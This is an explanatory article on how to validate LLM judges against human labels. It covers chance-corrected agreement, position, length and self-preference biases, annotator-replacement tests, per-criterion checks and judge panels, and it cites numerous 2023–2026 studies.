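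On the same benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found 85% agreement for GPT-4 without ties and 66% with them. Correcting the 66% for chance gives a kappa of 0.49, well inside the range that Norman and colleagues report. Ties account for at least half of the 36-point drop from 85% to 0.49, whichever adjustment is made first. Counting the ties first removes 19 points, and correcting for chance removes the other 17. Correcting for chance first, among the untied items, lowers 85% to 0.70, and counting the ties removes the remaining 21 points.

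RewardBench is a further check because its pairs have no ties. With two balanced labels, chance agreement is one half, so by the formula the gap should equal the share of items on which the judge and the label disagree. That share averages about 9%, close to the 10-point gap that Norman and colleagues found. Chance agreement therefore explains the gap well when there are no ties to leave out.

Ties lower judges' agreement with people so much because some judges hardly ever declare a tie, so they miss nearly all the ties that people declare. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a study of votes from the Chatbot Arena site, GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons a tie.

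It is still good advice to report kappa next to raw agreement. But the 39 points don't measure how much chance inflates a published agreement figure, and two figures are comparable only if both include the same items.

### Repeated runs and swapped positions

A judge can have a good kappa even when its errors all lean in one direction. The easiest check on a judge is to run it again on the same items to see whether its verdicts change. Norman and colleagues did this three to five times per item for 17 of the judges. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0, and turned off caching to prevent the software from returning stored answers. Earlier work they cite found that judges repeat more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1. Google's guidance treats large swings between runs as a sign that the scoring guide is ambiguous.

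Repeatability says nothing about whether the verdicts are right, since a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. To catch this, the tester shows each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. Norman and colleagues report the result in two ways. Position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts won by the answer in position A, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap. These are some of their results on MT-Bench, with repeatability measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

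| Judge | Repeatability | Position bias | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most repeatable judges in the study and also had the most position bias. A team that checked only repeatability would have ranked them first. MiniMax M2.7's flips go both ways and nearly cancel, so its position bias looks small even though almost one in five of its verdicts depends on the order or on noise.

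Noise alone can't produce a flip rate above one half. If a judge ignores position and prefers one particular answer with probability p each time, it picks different winners in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found flips on 55% of pairs across judges from four older open-weight model families, and on 79% for Gemma 2.

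Position bias has shrunk a lot in the strongest models. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its verdict on 65% of pairs when the two answers were swapped, and Claude-v1 on only 24%. Part of the improvement since then comes from easier pairs, because the answers in each 2023 pair came from the same model and were nearly alike. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the trend with results from multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents. It reports strong position effects in models under 32 billion parameters, much weaker ones in frontier models such as GPT-5.2, and almost none in models that reason at length before answering.

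Cheaper judges still need this check, using the kind of data they will judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries from SummEval, its verdict changed with the order of the summaries for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for one. The direction of the bias also varies, as the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing judges, favoured the first answer on average for every criterion and every language.

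The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicts as ties. This doubles the number of judgements and, as Awuni and colleagues point out, discards any real preference the judge had on the pairs with conflicting verdicts. Putting the answers in random order requires only one judgement per pair. Over many pairs the bias then favours neither system, but it can still make individual verdicts wrong.

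Norman and colleagues turn their findings into a five-step protocol for anyone about to use a judge:

1. **Correct for chance.** Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. **Swap positions.** Judge each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. **Repeat.** Measure repeatability over at least three runs at temperature 0 with caching off.
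4. **Use at least two benchmarks,** one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. **Check stable judges for bias.** If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This is a reasonable minimum, though the fifth step adds little for a team that has done the second. The position checks apply only to comparisons, so the company can skip them when it labels single conversations. For the fourth step, the company's own labelled sample is more useful than any public benchmark. The study used a single prompt and turned off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason, so the same judges may do better in practice.

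### Length

The protocol leaves out length bias, the tendency to favour long answers more than their content deserves. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that testers no longer need to treat length as a high priority.

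That seems premature. PRIMEAPE found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more. Norman and colleagues tested both of these models and found correlations with length of 0.010 and 0.001. Longer answers are often better because they cover more, so even an unbiased judge should probably show some correlation with length. Values this close to zero for every judge suggest that the measure detects little.

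PRIMEAPE also covers pairs that people called a tie. When a judge named a winner anyway, it chose the longer answer 69% of the time. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured longer answers slightly less than people did, so the bias isn't universal. Crude padding probably sways few current judges, but it is unclear whether the milder preference for longer answers has faded in the newest ones.

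The company can test for length bias without any pairs by comparing how often the judge passes long and short conversations that its staff labelled inconsiderate. If the judge passes the long ones much more often, it is probably giving credit for length.

### Preference for the judge's own text

A judge that ranks its own model's answers highly may be ranking them correctly. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they had too little data to say whether this was bias.

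Awuni and colleagues show that a judge's extra support for answers from its own model family can be a badly misleading measure of bias, because the families' answers can differ in quality. They had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from the same four families, though no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 16 points more support than it gave the other families' answers, while the Yi judge treated Yi answers like the rest. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's the weakest, so the Qwen judge's preference may partly reflect quality, and the Yi judge may have favoured Yi answers by rating them level with better ones.

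Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge shows how much a judge favours its own model family. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges therefore favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 points. Across all four families the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and controlling for which answers people had preferred did not reduce it.

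*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the average rank the other seven gave it (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight models favoured their own answers. Showing the models' names reduced the gap by 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

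Part of the 1.22 is an artefact. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the other seven down, so the ranks judges give to other models' answers look harsher than they should. This inflates the figure by about a seventh, and correcting for it leaves an effect of roughly one place out of eight. The study also has no human ranking to show which judges were right. A model that wrongly treats a drug as safe will both recommend it and rank that recommendation highly, which would count as self-preference even if the judge did not favour its own style.

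Familiar wording seems to be one cause of self-preference. In Awuni and colleagues' data, text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This is only a statistical association, and some of the effect remained. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds a remaining effect on a coding benchmark, where judges still favoured their own output among the texts most predictable to them. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, almost no self-preference remained in the same comparison.

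*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, however, used frontier models to judge answers from the same set of models and found no strong sign that they were more lenient towards their own family. Perhaps a judge's preferences matter less when the question is whether an answer is unsafe. Still, self-preference is the bias with the least evidence of improvement. If the company's chatbot and its judge come from the same developer, the company should try a second judge from another developer and see which judge's errors against the reference labels favour the chatbot.

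### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, which the company can't determine from any of these figures. The test checks whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's own members does.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label the same 100 random conversations as considerate or not.

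1. **Leave one person out.** The tester sets Ana's labels aside, so Ben and Chloe stand for the group.
2. **Score both candidates on each conversation.** The judge's score is the share of Ben and Chloe's labels that it matches, and Ana's score is the share that she matches.
3. **Count who does at least as well.** Say the two scores are equal on 78 conversations, the judge's is higher on 10 and Ana's on 12. Equal scores count for both, so the judge does at least as well on 88% and Ana on 90%.
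4. **Allow for cost.** A judge is much cheaper than Ana, so the tester subtracts an allowance, ε, from her figure. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. With 0.15, the judge's 88% has to beat 75%.
5. **Test the difference.** A paired t-test asks whether the judge's lead over the lowered bar could be luck. Here t is about −2.8, which is very unlikely to be luck, so the judge wins against Ana.
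6. **Repeat and count the wins.** The tester does the same for Ben and Chloe and tightens the test to allow for having run it three times. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which here means two of the three.

For graded scores, step 2 uses the distance from the other annotators' scores instead of exact matches. The test needs at least three annotators, because with only two, leaving one out would leave a single person to represent the group. It also usually needs 50 to 100 items.

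The judge passed even though Ana was slightly ahead, because passing only means that the judge isn't worse by more than the allowance, which the tester chooses. With an allowance of 0.1 instead of 0.15, the judge in the example would fail the comparison with her. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost every model failed with an allowance below 0.05 and almost every model passed with one above 0.3. A team should therefore fix and justify the allowance before it sees the results.

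The test can be hard to pass. None of the six models, including GPT-4o, passed it on MT-Bench, the source of the "over 80%" figure, but the data included only 120 items with about two labels each.

The test can also be far too easy to pass when one label is rare. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all agree that 5 of 100 conversations contain a factual error, a judge that never flags anything ties with each of them on 95 and loses on 5. Its 95% beats the bar of 85%, so it passes even though it finds no errors. Similarly, people gave the top score in 89% of SummEval's ratings of factual consistency, and a small Mistral model passed because it also gave mostly top scores. Across SummEval as a whole, the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. For factual errors, the company would need the version of the test from Calderon and colleagues that gives rare labels more weight.

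*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that mostly avoids this problem. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for panels of three human labels per item, replaces one human label on each item with the judge's, and computes alpha again. By default, the judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 − α) by no more than 10%, with a margin for sampling error. The judge that never flags anything would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.5 and fail. The test also doesn't need the same people to label every item, so it suits a company whose staff each label a different batch.

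Omar and colleagues ran 18 judges on 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Counting a pass with any of up to five prompting methods raises this to 47%, though that is a little generous because each judge gets several tries. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. One image dataset had known correct labels, so the team could use it to check the test itself. On that dataset, nine judge and prompt combinations were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

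Both tests take the annotators as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that the annotators and the judge share. They also become less meaningful when the annotators barely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge answering at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

### Why no agreement threshold suits every use

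It would be convenient to have a rule such as "kappa above 0.6 is good enough". Two judges with nearly the same kappa can be useful for quite different things, however. Suppose the company tries two more judges on its 1,000 conversations, 50 of which contain an error:

| | Cautious judge | Eager judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations flagged | 30 | 90 |
| Flags that are right | 25 (83%) | 45 (50%) |
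| Errors missed | 25 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 97% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Reported error rate (true rate 5%) | 3% | 9% |

If the company plans to email a correction to every flagged user without further checks, it needs the cautious judge, since half of the eager judge's emails would go to people who had received accurate answers. If staff will read each flagged conversation first, the eager judge is much better because it misses 5 errors instead of 25. Neither judge's raw count is a usable estimate of the error rate, but the company knows roughly how each judge errs and can correct for it. The eager judge has the higher balanced accuracy (0.93 against 0.75), so it would shrink a real difference between chatbots less.

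A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how often people agree with each other, which is probably much more on refusals than on tone. And kappa falls as errors become rarer, so a judge could drop below the threshold just because the chatbot had improved. The company would do better to set a separate requirement for each use before testing, such as that the judge finds at least 80% of factual errors and at least half of its flags are correct.

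## Checking each criterion separately

The company also needs a separate requirement for each criterion, because an average over several criteria can hide a failure on one of them. Suppose it adds a fourth question, whether the chatbot replied in the user's language, and tests the judge on all four:

| Criterion | Raw agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Reply in the user's language | 97% |
| Refusal | 95% |
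| Factual error | 92% |
| Considerate tone | 60% |
| **Average** | **86%** |

If about half the replies are considerate, the judge adds very little on tone despite the respectable average of 86%, because tossing a coin would match the tone labels 50% of the time.

Now suppose the company updates its chatbot, and the combined score (the share of the four checks that an average conversation passes) rises from 80% to 84%. Each check makes up a quarter of the score, so a 16-point rise in tone alone would produce this change. If only tone changed, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on tone are both 60%, the measured rise is a fifth of the real one, so tone would have to have improved by 80 points. The new version far more likely writes in a way the judge tends to pass, with longer replies or more apologies. The judge's good agreement on the other three criteria is irrelevant, because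 their pass rates didn't change.

The company therefore needs a separate table for each criterion, comparing the judge's labels with the reference labels. It can use the same conversations for all four tables by having people label each conversation on every criterion.

### Twenty-one questions about empathy

The closest published match to the company's tone question is *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. (This is a different team from the Kumar and colleagues who tested judges with and without source documents.) The researchers rated 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to help. They used four sets of questions about empathy, some existing and some new, with 21 questions in all. Some questions are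 nearly mechanical, such as how much the helper asked the other person to say more. Others are about how understood or cared for the person would feel.

Three experts in communication gave 3,150 ratings, three models gave another 3,150, and crowdworkers gave 2,844. The main measure was a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. The models agreed with each other fairly well, so the team used only one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the comparison with people:

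| Who is compared | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert with another | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| The judge with the experts' median rating | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Crowdworkers with the experts' median rating | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The range from 0.17 to 0.86 is easy to mistake for the agreement among experts, but it describes the judge against the experts. These are some of the questions behind it:

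| Question | Two experts (median pair) | Judge and experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the helper encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Did the helper give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Would the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Did the reply convey an understanding of the person's experience? | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Was the reply relevant? | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Did the helper dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 |

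Across all 21 questions, the judge tended to agree more with experts when the experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67). For crowdworkers, the correlation was only 0.17. The company can therefore get some idea of how well a judge will do before running it by checking how well its own labellers agree.

A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and the exceptions matter. The judge's average kappa is a decent 0.60 on the set of six questions that includes the one about dismissing emotions. Anyone who saw only that average would miss the 0.17 on that question, which a company looking for inconsiderate replies would care about more than the other five.

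Each question covered only about 50 conversations, so the individual kappas are imprecise, and the highest and lowest of the 21 are probably partly due to chance. The comparison also slightly favors the judge, because the judge was compared with the median of three experts, which smooths out individual quirks, while each expert was compared with one other person. However, the experts had little or no training on the questions and would probably have agreed more with each other if they had been trained.

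**Crowdworkers and experts judged empathy differently.** Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts found it dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the other three took it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, and showing understanding.

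Carelessness may not fully explain the crowdworkers' ratings. The people who had received the support also rated it on nine of the questions, and on six of those their ratings were closer to the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than to the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that both groups rate generously, and they may be right. Still, if the company wants to know how its users feel, experts may be the wrong people for the judge to match.

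Some of the 21 questions also measure nearly the same thing. For each of the three questions in one set, and eight of the nine in another, experts' ratings on the rest of the set predicted more than 90% of the variation in their ratings on that question. Asking separately whether a reply makes someone feel validated, affirmed, accepted and seen takes four labels but gives little more information than one. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, warns about chatbots that tell people they did everything right or treat feelings as facts. None of the questions covers this kind of over-validation, so a judge could match experts on every question and still give flattery top marks.

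The study also shows that comparing criteria by F1, a popular score that combines precision and sensitivity, can mislead. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 (out of 100) on questions with three possible answers and 32.0 on questions with seven, mainly because matching the exact answer is harder with more options. Turning a seven-point scale into pass or fail doesn't solve this, because a team that picks its cut-off after seeing the results can make almost any criterion look fine. On whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, for example, the F1 between one expert and the crowdworkers ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the cut-off.

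### Six safety criteria without human labels

"Safe" covers several criteria too. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges six yes-or-no questions about chatbot answers: whether the answer refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings, and took account of cultural cues in the request. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers. 300 answered requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions such as hiring, and 56 answered requests about more obvious harms such as violence and crime. The team then machine-translated everything from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

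The study had no human labels, so it could measure only whether judges were consistent, not whether their verdicts were correct. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, had also written the answers. It gave all 1,800 versions of them the same verdict on the safety of advice, which made it perfectly consistent on that criterion.

Another judge, Command-A, gave an advice answer the same safety verdict in different languages 98.67% of the time, yet its Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09. It hardly ever used one of the two labels. If the 98.67% is an average over pairs of languages, the two figures imply that the rarer label made up about 0.7% of its verdicts, or around 13 of the 1,800. An answer that got that label in one language had only about a 10% chance of getting it in another. The rarer label was presumably "unsafe", in which case the verdicts that a safety team would act on rarely recurred when the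 same answer was judged in another language.

The judges also disagreed with each other, and how much depended on both the criterion and the kind of request. For the English answers, alpha among the six judges, with the percentage of matching verdicts in brackets, was:

| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and other obvious harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
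| Safety | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Warnings | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Explanation | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

The other languages look similar, although the French and Farsi rows for advice are identical on all six criteria, presumably because of a copying mistake.

Even without human labels, disagreement between judges puts a minimum on their average error rate. If each answer has one right label, then whenever two judges differ, at least one of them is wrong. The judges differed on the safety of English advice in 26% of comparisons, so their average error rate there must be at least 13%.

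Much of the disagreement about advice may come from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields at all. When one judge out of six dissents, a third of the pairs disagree, so Haiku alone could account for most of the 26%. This looks like the same problem as with the Thai examiners. The prompt didn't specify whether giving financial advice is unsafe in itself, and the judges interpreted it differently. A clearer definition might fix much of the problem.

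Checking each criterion separately wouldn't fix every inconsistency. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Hindi version of an answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English version safe although it lacked them too. In the sample they read, this judge was better at identifying appropriate content than at detecting omissions. Their tests with paraphrased advice answers gave similarly uneven results, but these are harder to interpret because some of the edits made the chatbot's endorsement stronger or more cautious, which may justify a different safety verdict.

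### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

A team without human labels might run several judges and trust the labels they agree on. Whether this works depends on why the judges make mistakes.

Suppose three judges each label tone wrongly on 20% of conversations. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree 68% of the time, and a majority vote is wrong on only 10.4% of conversations. If they all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all label long apologies as considerate, they agree 100% of the time but the majority vote is wrong on 20%, so the panel with higher agreement is less accurate.

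Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested which case is closer to the truth. Their best data are 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each with ratings from three people and five judges. The criteria were task quality (whether the answer met requirements that a reader can verify), linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. The correlations between individual raters were:

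| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Last figure as a share of human agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the last two criteria, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreed with people much less. If judges and people were all measuring the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a person should be roughly the geometric mean of the first two columns. For linguistic acceptability, that would be 0.36, but the actual correlation is 0.21. The judges must therefore share something that people don't, or people must share something that the judges don't. The correlation for task quality is also lower than expected, but by much less (0.42 against 0.50).

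Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the judges' scores to see how much a panel helps. They held out one person and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two people. They report the results as angles, which convert to these approximate correlations:

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges averaged | Unlimited judges (estimate) | One person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
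| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Averaging across judges clearly helped on every criterion. On task quality, two judges were enough to beat a single person. On the other two criteria, even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall short of one person, because averaging removes the errors that differ between judges but leaves the ones they share. For hallucinations, the estimated shortfall is about 0.01, which is too small to matter in practice. The paper's conclusion that no panel reaches human level on this criterion is consistent with that estimate but overstates the problem.

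Holding one person out also makes the comparison fairer than the one in the empathy study. When Mukherjee and colleagues instead compared judges with the average of all three people, the correlation on task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519. That is above the 0.474 correlation between two people, but only because the judges had an easier target. The same effect probably contributed to the empathy judge's median of 0.60, compared with the experts' 0.58.

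The same paper gives more dramatic figures for a set of medical questions, where judges choosing between two answers had a kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. These figures are weaker evidence because the labels from the 15 human annotators were pooled without a record of who gave each one, so nobody can tell how well the annotators agreed with each other.

A panel is therefore a reasonable way to reduce noise once the company has checked it against people's judgments on the criterion in question. Agreement among the judges can't replace that check. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that teams choosing a panel could consider how well the judges agree, but selecting for agreement alone would favour judges that make the same mistakes. If the company uses a panel, it should choose judges whose errors, measured against the reference labels, fall on different conversations.

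### The same criterion on different text

A judge that passes on one criterion may have passed for only one kind of text. In *BenGER*, the German legal benchmark, people and models answered the same 15 exam tasks, and human reviewers graded 45 of the answers without knowing who wrote them. The main judge (GPT-5.4-mini) passed the alternative annotator test on the answers written by people, some with AI help, beating three of the five reviewers after the usual allowance for its lower cost. It beat none of the reviewers on the answers written by models, and all six judges in the study did worse on those answers.

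The judge may have failed partly because the sample was so small. There were only five reviewers, so the share of them that the judge beat could only change in steps of one-fifth, and the 95% interval for that share on human-written answers runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Only 15 of the answers were entirely model-written, and the test fails a judge by default if there is too little data to show that it is good enough. But the correlation between the judge and the reviewers, which doesn't depend on that default, also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64. On whether the legal result was correct, it fell from 0.76 to 0.62.

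In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They tested 11 models on 20 datasets, and every model agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. The two kinds of text came from different datasets with different tasks, and the models are now old, so neither study settles the matter alone, but together they make a decent case. A plausible reason is that a model's answer usually reads fluently and looks well organised even when a step in the reasoning is missing, so the judge has fewer surface clues to quality.

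This matters to the company because its chatbot wrote every reply the company wants to judge. People wrote the supportive replies in the empathy study, so the study's kappas may be higher than a judge would get on a chatbot's replies.

A judge's agreement with people can also vary by task. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used a model to label users' messages to a chatbot as collaborative or directive. Three people agreed moderately on these labels (a kappa of 0.506). The model's kappa with their majority label was 0.395 when the user wanted help with an outreach message, 0.217 for inventing acronyms, and 0.199 for generating images. With about 33 messages per task, those differences may be noise, but all three figures are worryingly low. If the company's chatbot handles both refund requests and health questions, the company should at least check the judge's errors on tone separately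 for each.

### Are explicit criteria safe and subjective ones not?

These results suggest a convenient rule of trusting the judge on explicit criteria, which depend on something visible in the text, and keeping people for subjective ones. In the empathy study, experts agreed most on visible behaviour such as asking questions and giving advice, and the judge did well there too. Judges agreed closely on refusals when the requests were about violence. In the Indian-language study, task quality was the criterion that readers could verify.

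But LLM judges often fail on explicit criteria. The six safety judges had an alpha of just 0.13 on whether English advice contained a warning, even though a warning is visible in the text. In *BenGER*, the judge agreed least with reviewers on formal correctness and terminology, which sound more clear-cut than the quality of a legal argument. One of the datasets used by Bavaresco and colleagues covers 63 grammatical properties of sentences. GPT-4o's average kappa on them was 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so it must have labelled some properties well and others badly.

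Factual accuracy is an explicit criterion only to someone who knows the facts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), experts and an LLM judge chose the better of two answers. Dietitians agreed with the judge 68% of the time and clinical psychologists 64%, where guessing would give 50%. In the earlier tests of judges with and without source documents, those checking summaries without the sources barely beat guessing.

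LLM judges do well on some criteria that sound subjective. The empathy judge reached 0.75 on how much emotional support a reply gave and 0.70 on how much effort the writer put in. A better example is *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which models propose formulas to explain scientific data. Judges decided whether a formula was scientifically valid, whether it recovered the structure of a hidden law, and whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory. Their kappas against the majority label of five experts were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77.

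All three criteria passed the study's check, since each kappa fell within the range found between pairs of experts. That check is rather lenient, because the judges were again compared with a majority verdict and had only to do no worse than the two experts who agreed least. But kappas around 0.8 are still good. The judge could assess "scientifically valid" because the team had turned it into a fixed list of requirements for each problem, drawn from published papers, and let the judge run code to test them.

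Splitting a vague criterion into checkable items is a promising way to make it usable, but the items need checking too. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to grade research plans using such items. For each research goal, a model extracted ten requirements from a published paper. For each requirement, a grading model then listed which of seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws", the relevant part of the plan violated. A requirement counted as met only if the list was empty. In early experiments, this gave better-grounded scores than asking for a rating directly.

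Machine-learning experts approved 84% of the extracted rubrics. For 70% of goals, they also preferred the plans of a model trained on these grades to the original model's. These results are encouraging for using the grades in training, where Goel and colleagues say they only have to point in the right direction. But the results don't show that the grader marked each item correctly. A company could write ten sensible requirements for a considerate reply and still have a judge that marks four of them incorrectly.

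If people can't agree on how to apply a criterion, their labels can't be used to validate a judge on it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's study of its own users, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) automatically classified a large sample of conversations by topic, purpose and other qualities. They checked each classifier separately against people's labels on public chatbot conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's blog post about the study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, puts the number of these public conversations at 149 and reports kappas between human labellers of 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for interaction quality. A kappa of 0.13 leaves almost nothing to validate a judge against, and a single accuracy figure covering every criterion would have hidden this.

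The gap between how well people agree with each other and how well the judge agrees with them also varies by criterion. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of which work tasks people bring to chatbots, used a model to judge which activities a conversation involved and how much of each activity the AI could do. The gap was larger on the second question.

It is more useful to ask whether people agree on a criterion, and whether the judge can see everything it needs to decide, than whether the criterion is explicit or subjective. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee success, as the question about dismissed emotions shows, so the company still has to test the judge. The test needs enough examples of both labels. Refusals were so rare among the advice answers that alpha between the safety judges ranged from 0.05 in Telugu to 0.60 in Arabic and Hindi, even though more than 99% of verdicts matched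 in each of these languages. Those figures are almost no evidence of how well the judges recognise a refusal.

### Choosing what to do with each criterion

The company should first check how well its labellers agree with each other, then how well the judge agrees with them, and read enough of the disagreements to know what caused them.

A criterion can be useful even if the judge is imperfect, as long as the company knows which way it errs. In a separate study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), one researcher labeled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the model's labels. The classifier for work, coursework and personal use agreed well with the researcher's labels, with a kappa of 0.82. Another classifier found most of the conversations in which users were expressing themselves, but also put that label on many where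 they were mainly asking for something. The study therefore treats its rate of self-expression as a noisy upper bound, which is much more useful than dropping the figure or reporting it as exact.

Dropping a criterion is sometimes the right choice, particularly when it duplicates another or when no decision depends on it.

| What the company finds | What to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People agree, the judge agrees with them nearly as well, and the sample has enough of both labels to measure its errors | **Use the judge and correct its results** | Refusals, with a correction for partial answers that the judge counts as refusals |
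| People disagree because they read the question differently, or the judge lacks a rule or document that people had | **Rewrite the criterion or the judge's instructions,** then label and test again | "Considerate" becomes "acknowledges the user's problem" and "does not blame the user" |
| People agree, but the judge still does badly with the same instructions and evidence | **Have people review a random sample,** and report the result with its margin of error | Drug doses that a pharmacist recognises as wrong and the judge accepts |
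| People disagree for reasons of value, and the answer matters | **Have several people review each sampled item,** and report the split | Whether blunt honesty about a user's mistake is considerate |
| People still disagree after a rewrite and no decision depends on the answer, or another criterion already covers it | **Drop it** | "Makes the user feel seen", when the company already measures whether the reply acknowledges the problem |

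## Correcting rates estimated from judge labels

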